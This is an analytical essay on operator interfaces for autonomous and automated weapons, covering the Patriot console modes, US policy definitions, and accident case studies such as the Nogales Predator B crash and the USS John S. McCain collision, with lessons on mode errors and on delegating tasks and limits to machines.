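# Operator Interfaces for Autonomous Weapons: Conveying Intent and Shaping Human Judgment

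## What an operator interface is and what it must convey

An operator interface is the hardware and software through which a person gives a system commands and receives information from it. On some weapons it is a joystick and a video feed. On others it is a van or a shipboard room full of consoles, alarms and status lights. Weapons that can find and attack targets on their own still need an interface so that someone can switch them on, set what they may attack and where, watch what they do and, in many cases, stop them. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Production of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, began in 1978, and the US Army fielded the Patriot air-defense missile in 1984. People have to give such a weapon all their instructions through the interface, and they learn most of what they know about its behavior from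 it.

### One exchange at a Patriot console

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a van with two operator consoles. Only the van has people in it during a fight. The US Army field manual *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) lists the van's displays and controls in enough detail to reconstruct an engagement step by step.

Long before a target appears, the crew enters the battery's location, the areas to search, the priorities, the launch zones and the rules for engaging. An operator then sets the weapon control status. "Weapons tight" lets the battery fire only at targets identified as hostile, while "weapons free" lets it fire at anything not positively identified as a friend. The operator also picks an engagement mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes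 that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it.

When the crew has chosen automatic mode and an aircraft flies into range, the computer puts a symbol on the scope showing where the aircraft is and whether it counts as hostile, unknown or friendly. It can add the aircraft's altitude, its threat level and the predicted point of intercept. It also ranks the targets in the order it will engage them, and an alarm may sound.

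The operator acknowledges the alert, which silences the alarm. Moving a cursor onto the aircraft's symbol and pressing the "hook" key selects that aircraft for the next command. The operator then requests a friend-or-foe check, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and calls up the aircraft's flight path so far. If the path looks like that of a friendly aircraft coming home, the operator relabels the target as a friend and presses "engage hold", which forbids any automatic launch against it. If a missile is already on its way, the operator needs "hold fire", which also orders the missile to destroy itself. A third button, "cease fire", lets a missile already in the air keep going.

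If the operator had done nothing, the battery would have fired, whereas in semi-automatic mode doing nothing would have spared the aircraft. Inaction therefore works as a command, and its effect depends on a mode switch that somebody may have set hours earlier.

### Defining the interface and the weapons

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes the interface as the physical link between operator and machine, which can include buttons, control panels, dashboards and touchscreens. The international standard ISO 9241-110 defines it slightly more abstractly, as every component of an interactive system that serves to "provide information and controls for the user to accomplish specific tasks". Both definitions include information and controls, and a weapon needs both because its crew must be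 able to tell when to abort an attack and have a working control to do so.

According to Puscas, the interface keeps a person in charge of an autonomous weapon by letting operators monitor what it does and deactivate or override it if it misbehaves. This describes supervision well, but in the Patriot example the crew makes many of its decisions earlier, when it enters zones and priorities. Puscas notes that people also exercise control in other ways, such as restricting the types of target a weapon may attack or where a commander may use it. The interface matters most when those restrictions turn out to be wrong or no longer fit the situation.

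Most discussion of the weapons themselves starts from the definitions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive from the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s that detects enemy radar transmitters and dives into them. Even so, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the Harpy only "arguably" autonomous under the US definition.

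An operator-supervised weapon, such as Patriot in automatic mode, is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can watch engagements and stop them. The directive also requires that the operator be able to end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that takes effect too late doesn't meet the requirement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier selects a tank and the missile guides itself to it. A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a given model.

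These categories describe how a machine is used at least as much as the machine itself. Patriot moves from one category to another when an operator changes its mode. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", supervising a machine that can carry out the whole mission. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still has to make the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The definitions may also change, since by July 2026 the White House had ordered the Defense Department to review and update the directive within 90 days.

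### Norman's two gaps

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave interface designers a simple model of how people use devices, best known from the 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. A person forms a goal, decides to act, works out which actions will serve the goal and carries them out. The person then perceives what has happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Problems arise at two gaps, which Norman calls gulfs. The gulf of execution is between what the person wants and what the controls allow. The gulf of evaluation is between what the system is doing and what the person can tell about it.

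Norman's own refrigerator had both. Its two dials appeared to control the freezer and the fresh food compartment separately, but there was only one thermostat, and the dials adjusted it and the split of cold air between the compartments. Someone who wanted only a colder freezer had no obvious way to get it. The temperature also took about a day to settle, so it was hard to tell what turning a dial had done.

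On the Patriot console, the execution gap appears when the operator wants to avoid hitting a plane. No single button does this, so the operator has to choose between "engage hold", "hold fire" and "cease fire", depending on whether a missile has left the launcher. Trained crews know the difference, but they have to recall it in seconds. The evaluation gap appears in the hostile symbol, which shows the computer's conclusion from radar data and friend-or-foe replies. The track data in the Army's list are altitude and threat level, with nothing about how sure the computer is of the label, so a strong identification and a weak one could look the same.

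The two gaps correspond to two directions of information flow. Intent travels from the person to the machine, and evidence about the world and the machine travels back.

Norman's account fits weapons less well, for two reasons. Norman mostly had in mind one person using a device for their own ends. On a battlefield, the goal usually belongs to a commander somewhere else, so some of the intent can be lost before the operator touches a control. A weapon can also move out of contact with its operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep adjusting their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Once a link drops, the operator can no longer send instructions or see what the machine is doing, and the machine continues with the last instructions it received.

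### Carrying out intent: the 2018 US working paper

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, which the US government submitted to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in August 2018, focuses on the first direction, from intent to action. It holds that the key issue is "ensuring that machines help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. On this view, users who mean to follow the law of war can do so if their weapons do what they intend. The United States aims to achieve this through reliable engineering, training and clear interfaces, which its policy requires to be readily understandable to trained operators.

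The paper's most useful idea is the separation of judgment from control. Control is command over what the weapon does. Judgment is thinking about whether, and against whom, to use force. The US delegation imagined an operator with meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the system recommends. That person has full control and exercises little, if any, judgment. (The research on why people slip into this goes under the name automation bias.)

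The delegation argued that automation can also give operators more time to understand the situation by taking over basic tasks. It can even carry out a person's intentions by taking control away from them. The US Air Force has a system that takes the controls when a jet is about to fly into the ground, pulls it clear and hands control back to the pilot. No pilot intends to hit the ground, so the system carries out the pilot's intentions better than the pilot was doing.

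This distinction seems right, and it creates a problem for interface designers because the number of decisions a person makes is a poor measure of how much judgment they exercise. A console that requires approval for every shot may produce less judgment than one that requires a few approvals and leaves time to think about them.

The jet is an easy case, however, because the pilot's intention is never in doubt. For weapons, the delegation cited examples such as the Hellfire, a missile that homes in on a target an operator has identified. It argued that such a missile makes no decision of its own when it "selects" that target. This is convincing for the Hellfire but less so for another of the delegation's examples, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which can sense a category of target, in this case radars, and guide itself to one. The operator intends to hit enemy radars of a certain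 kind. Whether the missile does so depends on how well its programmed category matches what the operator had in mind, and on what else in the area fits that category.

The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. The United States opposed new international standards and wanted the talks to move away from the phrase "human control", which other participants favored. Critics think the phrase describes something real that is being lost. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that decades of automated air defense have eroded human control.

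The United States concluded from studies of accidental Patriot shoot-downs that failures often come from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent. Hawley, who took part in the Army's research after Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, thinks the crews did what they had been trained to do. Hawley adds that in automatic mode, the system gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. If that's correct, "operator error" misdescribes much of what went wrong, and training alone would not have fixed it.

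### Unintended engagements

When intent fails to get through, the result may be an unintended engagement, a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Accidentally killing civilians or friendly troops is the obvious case, but the Defense Department directive also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what people intended, a weapon can cause an unintended engagement even when it works exactly as designed. The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a cause of failure, along with malfunctions, software errors and jamming.

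An attack can be unintended even if its target was authorized. The United States gave the example of a cease-fire reached after a commander has authorized an attack but before the weapon strikes. The commander no longer wants the target hit. US policy therefore requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and the 2023 directive adds a similar limit on area. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

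Just Security describes a harder version, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. A good interface could report that the formation has broken up and prompt the operator to decide what to do, but only while the radio link holds. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drones have to rely on instructions set before launch, which means that somebody at a console had to foresee that the tanks might scatter.

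### Why so much of the evidence comes from elsewhere

The record of automated weapons firing in combat is short, and much of it is secret. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which brought down allied aircraft. That rate is alarming, but eleven cases are far too few to separate the effect of a display from that of training or bad luck.

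Aviation, shipping and remotely piloted aircraft provide some of the missing evidence. Cockpits and ships' bridges have had extensive automation for decades. Civil accident investigators publish detailed accounts of what the screens showed and what the crew pressed, and researchers can put pilots in a simulator and change one feature of a display at a time. Remotely piloted aircraft are closer to autonomous weapons because their operators also sense the machine and its surroundings only through the interface. Puscas notes that most of the available research concerns older, more predictable automation, but defends using it, arguing that operators often can't see the difference and may face very similar problems. Hawley agrees that the old lessons apply to newer systems and complains that developers keep ignoring them.

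The 2018 US paper cautions that what people learn about controlling one weapon may have limited relevance to another. This concern applies most to findings about particular buttons and layouts. Findings about human attention and memory probably apply more widely, because these work in much the same way whichever weapon a person is operating.

An interface that works well for airline pilots might still fail an air-defense crew, partly because some features of war have no good civilian counterpart. An airline crew does not normally face an enemy who studies its displays and feeds them false data. A pilot in doubt can often climb, slow down or go around, while an air-defense crew that holds fire may let a real missile through. Pilots soon find out whether the aircraft climbed, but Hawley doubts that the crew that destroyed a US Navy F-18 in 2003 knew for certain what it had hit. Airline pilots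 also have thousands of hours of practice, whereas the Army, by Hawley's account, reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War.

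## Hand controls, touchscreens and modes

A command given by hand goes through several steps before a machine acts on it. An engine lever for the Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft built by General Atomics, illustrates these steps. US Customs and Border Protection flew an unarmed Predator B to watch the Mexican border, with a pilot at a console in a ground station. The lever, called the condition lever, is on the console and controls the fuel valve and the propeller blades.

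When the pilot moves the lever, the console turns the lever's position into a number from 0 to 100, which software then interprets. In its *Brief of Accident* (2007) on a crash of this aircraft, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that up to 33 the engine runs normally, from 33 to 66 the fuel valve closes, and above 66 the propeller blades also turn edge-on to the wind to cut drag. The console sends the command by radio, and a small motor on the aircraft moves the valve. Sensors then send engine data back to the ground, where a display should let the pilot see whether the command worked.

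Any of these steps can fail. The radio link can drop the command, or the confirmation can appear on a screen the pilot isn't looking at. The software's interpretation is the least obvious point of failure, because the pilot can put the lever exactly where they meant to and still give the wrong order. In 2006 the ground station had two nearly identical consoles, and the same lever adjusted the camera on the one that was not controlling the aircraft.

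### Controls that match their effects

Designers try to make a control move the way its effect moves, which human-factors researchers call control-display compatibility. A car's steering wheel is compatible because turning it right takes the car right, whereas pushing a boat's tiller left swings the bow right. Sailors learn to use a tiller, but incompatible controls take longer to learn, and people under pressure are more likely to move them the wrong way.

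With remote control, the compatibility between the stick and the aircraft's movement can change during a single flight. If a pilot on the ground is watching a small drone fly away, pushing the stick right sends it to the pilot's right. When the drone turns around and comes back, the same push sends it to the pilot's left. A camera in the drone's nose solves this, because the pilot then steers relative to the picture.

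Controls should also be hard to mistake for each other. In the Second World War, American bomber pilots sometimes raised the landing gear after touching down when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side. A small wheel on the landing gear control and a flap shape on the flap control let pilots tell them apart by touch.

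Shaping controls like the things they operate works only if each control has one job. A lever that works the fuel valve from one seat and the camera from another can't be shaped like both, and a touchscreen button has no shape to feel.

Pushing the Predator B's lever forward opened the fuel valve in one case and the camera's iris, the hole that lets in light, in the other. The lever was not badly designed for either job alone, but its middle position caused trouble. Camera operators usually kept the lever there because it left the iris where it was, but when the lever controlled the engine, the same position shut the engine down.

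### Mode error

A mode is a state of a system that determines what its controls do. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares it to pressing the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player and turning off the television instead, because the remote was still in TV mode.

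According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the system's state and a system that treats the same input differently in different states. The person and the remote therefore both contributed to the error. There are always at least two ways to prevent a mode error, because designers can make the state easier to notice or keep the control's meaning the same in every state.

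The best-known work on modes comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argue that each extra mode in flexible automation gives operators another option but also requires them to know what it does, when to choose it and whether it is active. Modern automation makes this harder by changing modes without a command from the operator, for instance when an aircraft reaches a set altitude.

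The pair had earlier put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight designed to expose gaps in their understanding of a computerized cockpit. Fourteen had flown such aircraft in regular service and six had just finished training for them. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, only four responded correctly. Thirteen didn't understand how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff, and three understood it but couldn't apply that knowledge in time. In another part of the flight, eight pilots selected the approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

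The researchers chose situations that rarely come up, so those failure rates do not describe ordinary flights. They do show that experience is weak protection in rare situations, since five of the eight pilots surprised by the approach mode were experienced. One participant said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The results also distinguish two problems that look the same to an observer. Some pilots had lost track of the mode, and a clearer display could have helped them. Others did not know what the mode would do, so a large, bright label naming it would have helped them little.

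Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic fire settings are modes in the same sense. In automatic mode the system fires unless the crew intervenes, so they can make a mode error without touching anything.

### The Nogales crash

On the night of April 24, 2006, the border agency's Predator B took off from an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. A pilot employed by General Atomics flew the aircraft from the first console, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. The checklist required the pilot to set the second console's levers to match the first's before transferring control.

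Shortly after 3 a.m. the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. The pilot told the agent they needed to switch places, and the agent left the ground station. By the pilot's account to investigators, the pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and did not match the levers. The second console's condition lever was still in the middle position, where it had been holding the camera's iris steady.

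According to recorded data reported by the NTSB, control passed to the second console at 3:32:57. One second later, the lever registered in the stop position and the fuel valve closed. An engine-out warning appeared on one of the console's lower screens at 3:33:01.

The machine confirmed what it had done within four seconds, but the pilot missed it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains why. The first console normally showed engine data at eye level, and the data turned red when something was wrong. The second console usually didn't show it there, because a camera operator doesn't need it. The warning appeared on the lower screen among several others, in no order of urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped.

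The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and concluded that the second console had frozen too. The ground crew switched off the radio link, which was a sensible remedy for a frozen console. The aircraft would then follow a stored procedure, climbing to a set altitude and circling until someone restored contact. But the engine had stopped, so the aircraft could not climb. Running on its battery, it had shut down its satellite link to save power, and its automatic ignition did not work without that link. It sank below the radio's line of sight and hit the ground at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

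The pilot phoned an instructor, who came over from another building, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the crew could no longer control the aircraft. The second console had never frozen, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly recognized the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine.

The board's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor, who was supposed to be in the room. It listed unresolved console freezes, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors. It is fair to hold the pilot partly to blame, since the checklist would have worked. But the pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, and the training records showed no specific instruction in switching consoles. The pilot also had 519 hours on the older Predator A, but its consoles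 have no condition lever to match when switching.

Another hurried pilot might have done the same. A log showed 16 console freezes on this aircraft since the previous December, so urgent transfers were foreseeable. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew had also shut down the engine of a very similar drone, the Altair, while switching operating positions, though they managed to restart it.

The NTSB wrote in its letter that giving one lever two functions could cause an unintended shutdown if crews did not follow procedure, and it asked the agency to make General Atomics change the system. Someone had already proposed a lockout that would block a transfer while the levers did not match. This seems better than a checklist because it would work even if the pilot forgot the procedure. As of October 2007, the board couldn't say how well the lockout worked because neither the agency nor the company had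 released the design details.

However, a lockout could prevent someone from taking control in an emergency when the other station is unable to cooperate. The designers of a US Navy steering system had faced the same trade-off and dealt with it by adding a mode.

### The USS John S. McCain

In the early hours of August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was heading for Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Sailors controlled its steering and engines through a touchscreen system made by Northrop Grumman, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica in 2019, describe how steering passed from one station to another. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button. In backup manual mode, one station could take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere in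 the ship could steer without waiting for permission if an attack destroyed the bridge.

The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, used backup mode for a different reason. The system had issued 63 alerts that August, mostly about steering and mostly cleared quickly, and Sanchez no longer trusted its automation in crowded water. The pilots in the simulator study had similarly switched from the flight computer to a simpler panel in busy moments. This is a natural response to a confusing machine, but on the McCain the mode that felt simpler lacked the safeguard, and the danger was not clear to Sanchez.

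At about 5:20 a.m. the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed together. Sanchez ordered the crew to leave the wheel with the helmsman and give the throttles to a sailor at the next station, the lee helm. During the change, steering also moved to the lee helm, and nobody has established how. The three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have transferred steering, but the system's logs showed no malfunction, and the NTSB judged that someone at the lee helm had probably taken steering unintentionally.

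The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and called out a loss of steering. The ship could still be steered, but only from the station a few feet away. Each of the two screens showed which station had control in a small box, with green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary letter, but neither sailor noticed it.

Then the crew made a second mode error. The McCain has two propeller shafts, and the system can link, or "gang", their throttles so that moving one moves both. The crew had to transfer control of the shafts one at a time, which unlinked the throttles. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them again, but according to the logs they stayed separate. When ordered to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the right one kept driving the ship at around 20 knots.

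The destroyer turned left by more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds while Sanchez watched an indicator that showed the rudders at zero. The ship hit the tanker Alnic MC three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

According to NTSB findings published in the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing the emergency override at the ship's control console would have restored steering and probably avoided the collision, but an emergency control does not help a crew that has misunderstood the emergency.

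The NTSB and the Navy both mainly blamed factors other than the interface. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the failures in its title as the probable cause and the use of backup mode as a contributing factor. The Navy blamed its crew's complacency and disregard for procedure. There is evidence for both views. The lee helmsman was badly short of sleep, the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before, and the chief petty officer who trained the sailors had received less than an hour of instruction. Other destroyers had also used the system for years without a major accident.

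That last point is weaker than it sounds. The Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no reports on this system until 2018, so smaller mix-ups could have gone unrecorded. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". Poor training and a confusing interface worsen each other's effects, and we can't tell from one accident how much each contributed.

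### What the Navy changed

USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that crews the Navy surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding office, called the touchscreen helm "overly complex" and described it as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". The Navy decided to put physical throttles on every destroyer with the touchscreen system, including 32 already in service.

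Physical throttles give the operator immediate feedback through the hand and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, according to a passage of the NTSB report quoted by Task & Purpose. If the McCain's lee helmsman had pulled back one of two side-by-side levers, the gap between them would have been easy to see and feel.

A throttle lever would not have prevented the first error, however, because steering would still have moved to the wrong station. To address this, the NTSB recommended that destroyers stay in computer-assisted mode except in an emergency, so that transfers would again need two people. It also asked for written instructions for moving control between stations, which the McCain's bridge had lacked, and for sailors to show that they could carry out the transfers.

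The Navy also set out to make its bridges more alike. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* notes that consoles and software differed from ship to ship, and two sailors on the McCain's bridge that night had come from a cruiser without the touchscreen system. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then the Navy's chief engineer, wanted sailors to find the ship's heading in the same place on every screen.

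Progress has been slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that crews from two destroyers were training on the physical throttles in November 2022. By May 2025, sailors from the USS Delbert D. Black, the first destroyer due to get new steering and propulsion software, had trained on it ashore before its installation. The Navy developed the software for aircraft carriers and now wants to use it across the fleet. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors Receive Ship Control* (Ell, 2025) quotes a training leader who says that it looks and feels different from what destroyer crews are used to. Until the older versions are gone, a sailor who changes ships may have one more layout to learn. The Navy's public accounts describe sailors' preferences and feedback but don't include error rates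 before and after the change, which would be better evidence.

### Game controllers

If sailors prefer controls they can hold, video-game controllers are the cheapest available. Armed forces have used them, or close copies, to drive bomb-disposal robots, aim cameras and fly small drones, because games companies have spent decades refining the shape, replacements are easy to buy, and many recruits grew up with them and already know where the buttons are.

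The US Navy's Virginia-class submarines have cameras on a mast instead of a traditional periscope. Junior sailors complained that the joystick for turning the cameras was heavy and clumsy, and in 2017 the Navy said it would switch to Xbox 360 controllers. The joystick and its control panel cost about $38,000, and the controller less than $30. According to Lockheed Martin, which worked on the system, sailors who tried the controller figured it out within minutes, whereas the joystick took hours of training.

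That claim is plausible, but it comes from a contractor's summary of its own trial, which doesn't give the number of sailors, the tasks or the mistakes they made. Michael Rupp, Paul Oppold and Daniel McConnell published two controlled experiments in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2015 that compared an Xbox 360 controller with a joystick and keyboard. Participants had to keep a moving marker on target while handling other tasks. They made fewer tracking errors with the game controller, even after training on both devices. They also rated it easier to use and less mentally tiring.

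This is decent evidence that a game controller is a good tool for steering a camera or a small vehicle, but it doesn't show that the controller is safe for operating a weapon. A tracking task measures how accurately people move something. The crews at Nogales and on the McCain had no trouble moving their controls, but they were wrong about what the controls were connected to, and operators can't learn that from a controller's familiar shape.

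Familiarity could even make matters worse. A game controller has about a dozen buttons, so a system with many functions has to give some buttons several meanings. Players are used to this. In many games the same trigger fires a gun on foot and accelerates a car, and a player who gets it wrong loses a few seconds. Players also build up habits, and a habit from one layout carries over to the next whether or not it fits. The Nogales pilot's 519 hours on the Predator A were real experience with a similar-looking system, and they gave no practice with the lever that mattered. (Spoken commands avoid the shared buttons, but they are open to misunderstandings of their own.)

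The $38,000 joystick isn't necessarily better, since it could have the same hidden modes and take longer to learn. But "soldiers pick it up in minutes" is evidence about training time, not about whether they notice mode changes. A better trial would change the mode without warning while people were busy, then record how long they took to notice and what they pressed in the meantime.

### The drone-boat accident of June 2025

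Uncrewed boats can also endanger people who are not at the controls. On June 23, 2025, the US Navy was towing small drone boats out of a California harbor for a test when one accelerated past its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

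Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. The drone boat was supposed to stay in neutral, with its autonomy software off, until it was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 meters away from every other object, but it was tied to one. It sped off, swerved across the towboat's path and pulled it over, while the captain had no means of taking control.

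The drone's attempt to move away from the towboat would have been correct in open water but was dangerous under tow. The accident closely resembles a mode error, except that the operator on the dock did not mean to send any such command.

The accounts differ on how much the software contributed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 that the accident came from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside companies' autonomy software. The source gave the same explanation for a crash the month after the accident, in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Less is public about that crash, and it isn't clear whether any operator's command contributed.

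After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats prominently display their current mode. A towboat captain can now see whether the drone behind is about to act on its own. The operator on the dock needs the same information on the console before sending a command.

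## Setting tasks and limits for one machine or many

An operator who sends out a drone to find and attack targets on its own may be unable to correct it later, because the radio link may have failed by the time something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to delegate, which means expressing the intent beforehand as a task and a set of limits and leaving the detailed steps to the machine.

### Settings that stand in for intentions

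Suppose a commander wants to stop a company of enemy tanks from crossing a bridge before dawn. No drone has a control for that goal, so the operator's screen might offer a list of target types, a map to draw an area on, a start and end time, a maximum number of attacks, and a menu of actions for the drone to take if the radio link fails. The operator picks "tank", draws a box around the road to the bridge, enters 3:00 to 5:30, allows two attacks and chooses "return home".

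*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends limits of this sort on target type, task, area, time and effects, along with fail-safes. US policy already requires limits on time and area. These limits matter because something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the attack, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

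A machine can check each setting against something it measures, such as its position or the time, but it can't measure the commander's intent. Each setting is a stand-in for part of that intent, and it works only as long as following the setting also serves the intent.

| Setting | Intention behind it | What the machine checks | What the setting leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type: tank | Hit the tanks that threaten the bridge | Whether the sensor data match a stored category | A tank whose crew is surrendering, a wreck, a tank that friendly troops have captured |
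| Area: a box around the road | Fight only where the enemy is alone | Whether the target's estimated position is inside the box | Civilians or friendly troops who enter the box after launch |
| Time window: 3:00 to 5:30 | Attack while the tanks still matter | The clock | A cease-fire at 4:00, or a bridge that has already collapsed |
| Number of engagements: two | Use no more force than the job needs | A count of attacks so far | Whether the first attack already stopped the column, and how much harm each one does |
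| Lost contact: return home | Don't let the drone act unsupervised | How long ago the last radio signal arrived | Whether the cause is jamming, a hill or a broken antenna, and whether the way home is safe |

The box on the map is probably the clearest case of a limit that leaves out part of the operator's intent. The operator draws it because nobody but the enemy uses the road at night. If a family drives into it at 4:00, an attack on a tank beside their car would still meet every limit. The operator meant "attack tanks here unless civilians arrive" but gave the machine only the first half of that order.

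Adding "unless civilians arrive" to the menu would require a sensor that can pick out civilians at night, software that recognizes them, and a rule for how close is too close. Each would be another imperfect stand-in. Some alternatives lie outside the interface. Boulanin and colleagues suggest using such weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out during the operation. They also recommend that a person be able to supervise the weapon and intervene, which requires a working communications link.

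The drone-boat accident in California and the Nogales crash both happened partly in this way. The boat's rule to keep 80 meters away from other objects was a sensible stand-in for "don't hit anything", but it did not account for the towline. At Nogales, the Predator B's lost-contact procedure of climbing and circling kept the aircraft safe only while the engine was running.

Narrower settings make a weapon easier to predict. A drone that may attack one kind of vehicle, in a 500-meter box, for ten minutes, is less likely to surprise its operator than one that searches a valley all night. It is also more likely to return without attacking because its targets were outside the box. Commanders who need results therefore have a reason to set a larger box.

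Human subordinates also get their orders in advance, and armies check that they have understood them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a mostly US Army team, describe two briefings that follow an order. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own part in it. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out and what the risks are. These briefings can reveal misunderstandings before anyone leaves, but people still make mistakes. In the team's example, the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, units relied on the radio instead of meeting face to face, and in the confusion an American A-10 attacked US Marines.

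A console can repeat the settings and ask the operator to confirm them. This catches a mistyped coordinate but can't expose a misunderstanding about the purpose, because the console only repeats what the operator entered. It would come closer to the back briefing if it ran the settings on recent surveillance footage and marked everything the drone would have attacked. The operator might then discover that the "tank" setting also picks up combine harvesters.

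### Calling a play

Filling in every setting by hand takes time, and each extra machine adds more. Sports teams solve a similar problem with named plays. The players already know what each play involves, so the coach only has to call its name and add a detail or two if the situation requires it.

Christopher Miller, a researcher at Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman applied this to machines in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*. They argue that the person and the machine need a shared model of how big tasks break down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then delegate anything from a whole mission to a single step, depending on the situation.

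Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator starts with three plays, including "Airfield Denial". Its template contains an approach, an attack and a return, and may include an attack on air defenses. The operator must click on a map to mark the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.

After that, the operator can press "Finish Plan" and let the planning software fill in the rest, including which aircraft to send. Or the operator can specify the approach in more detail, choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, and set altitude limits. If the orders are impossible, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports this. A workable plan for several aircraft takes as few as five selections.

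Miller lists five ways of delegating. A supervisor can set a goal, order a plan, rule things out, require certain things to happen along the way, or give general priorities for weighing outcomes. The prototype handled only plans and requirements.

The missing methods matter a great deal for weapons. An aircraft ordered to fly an airfield-denial mission can fly it perfectly and leave the runway usable, so that order differs from one to put the airfield out of action. The prototype also had no way to enter a prohibition such as "do not fly through this valley". Miller thought prohibitions would need only a small change to the interface. This is believable for a valley, which does not move and is on the map. A condition such as "unless civilians arrive" is harder, since the machine would have to detect the event as well as store the rule.

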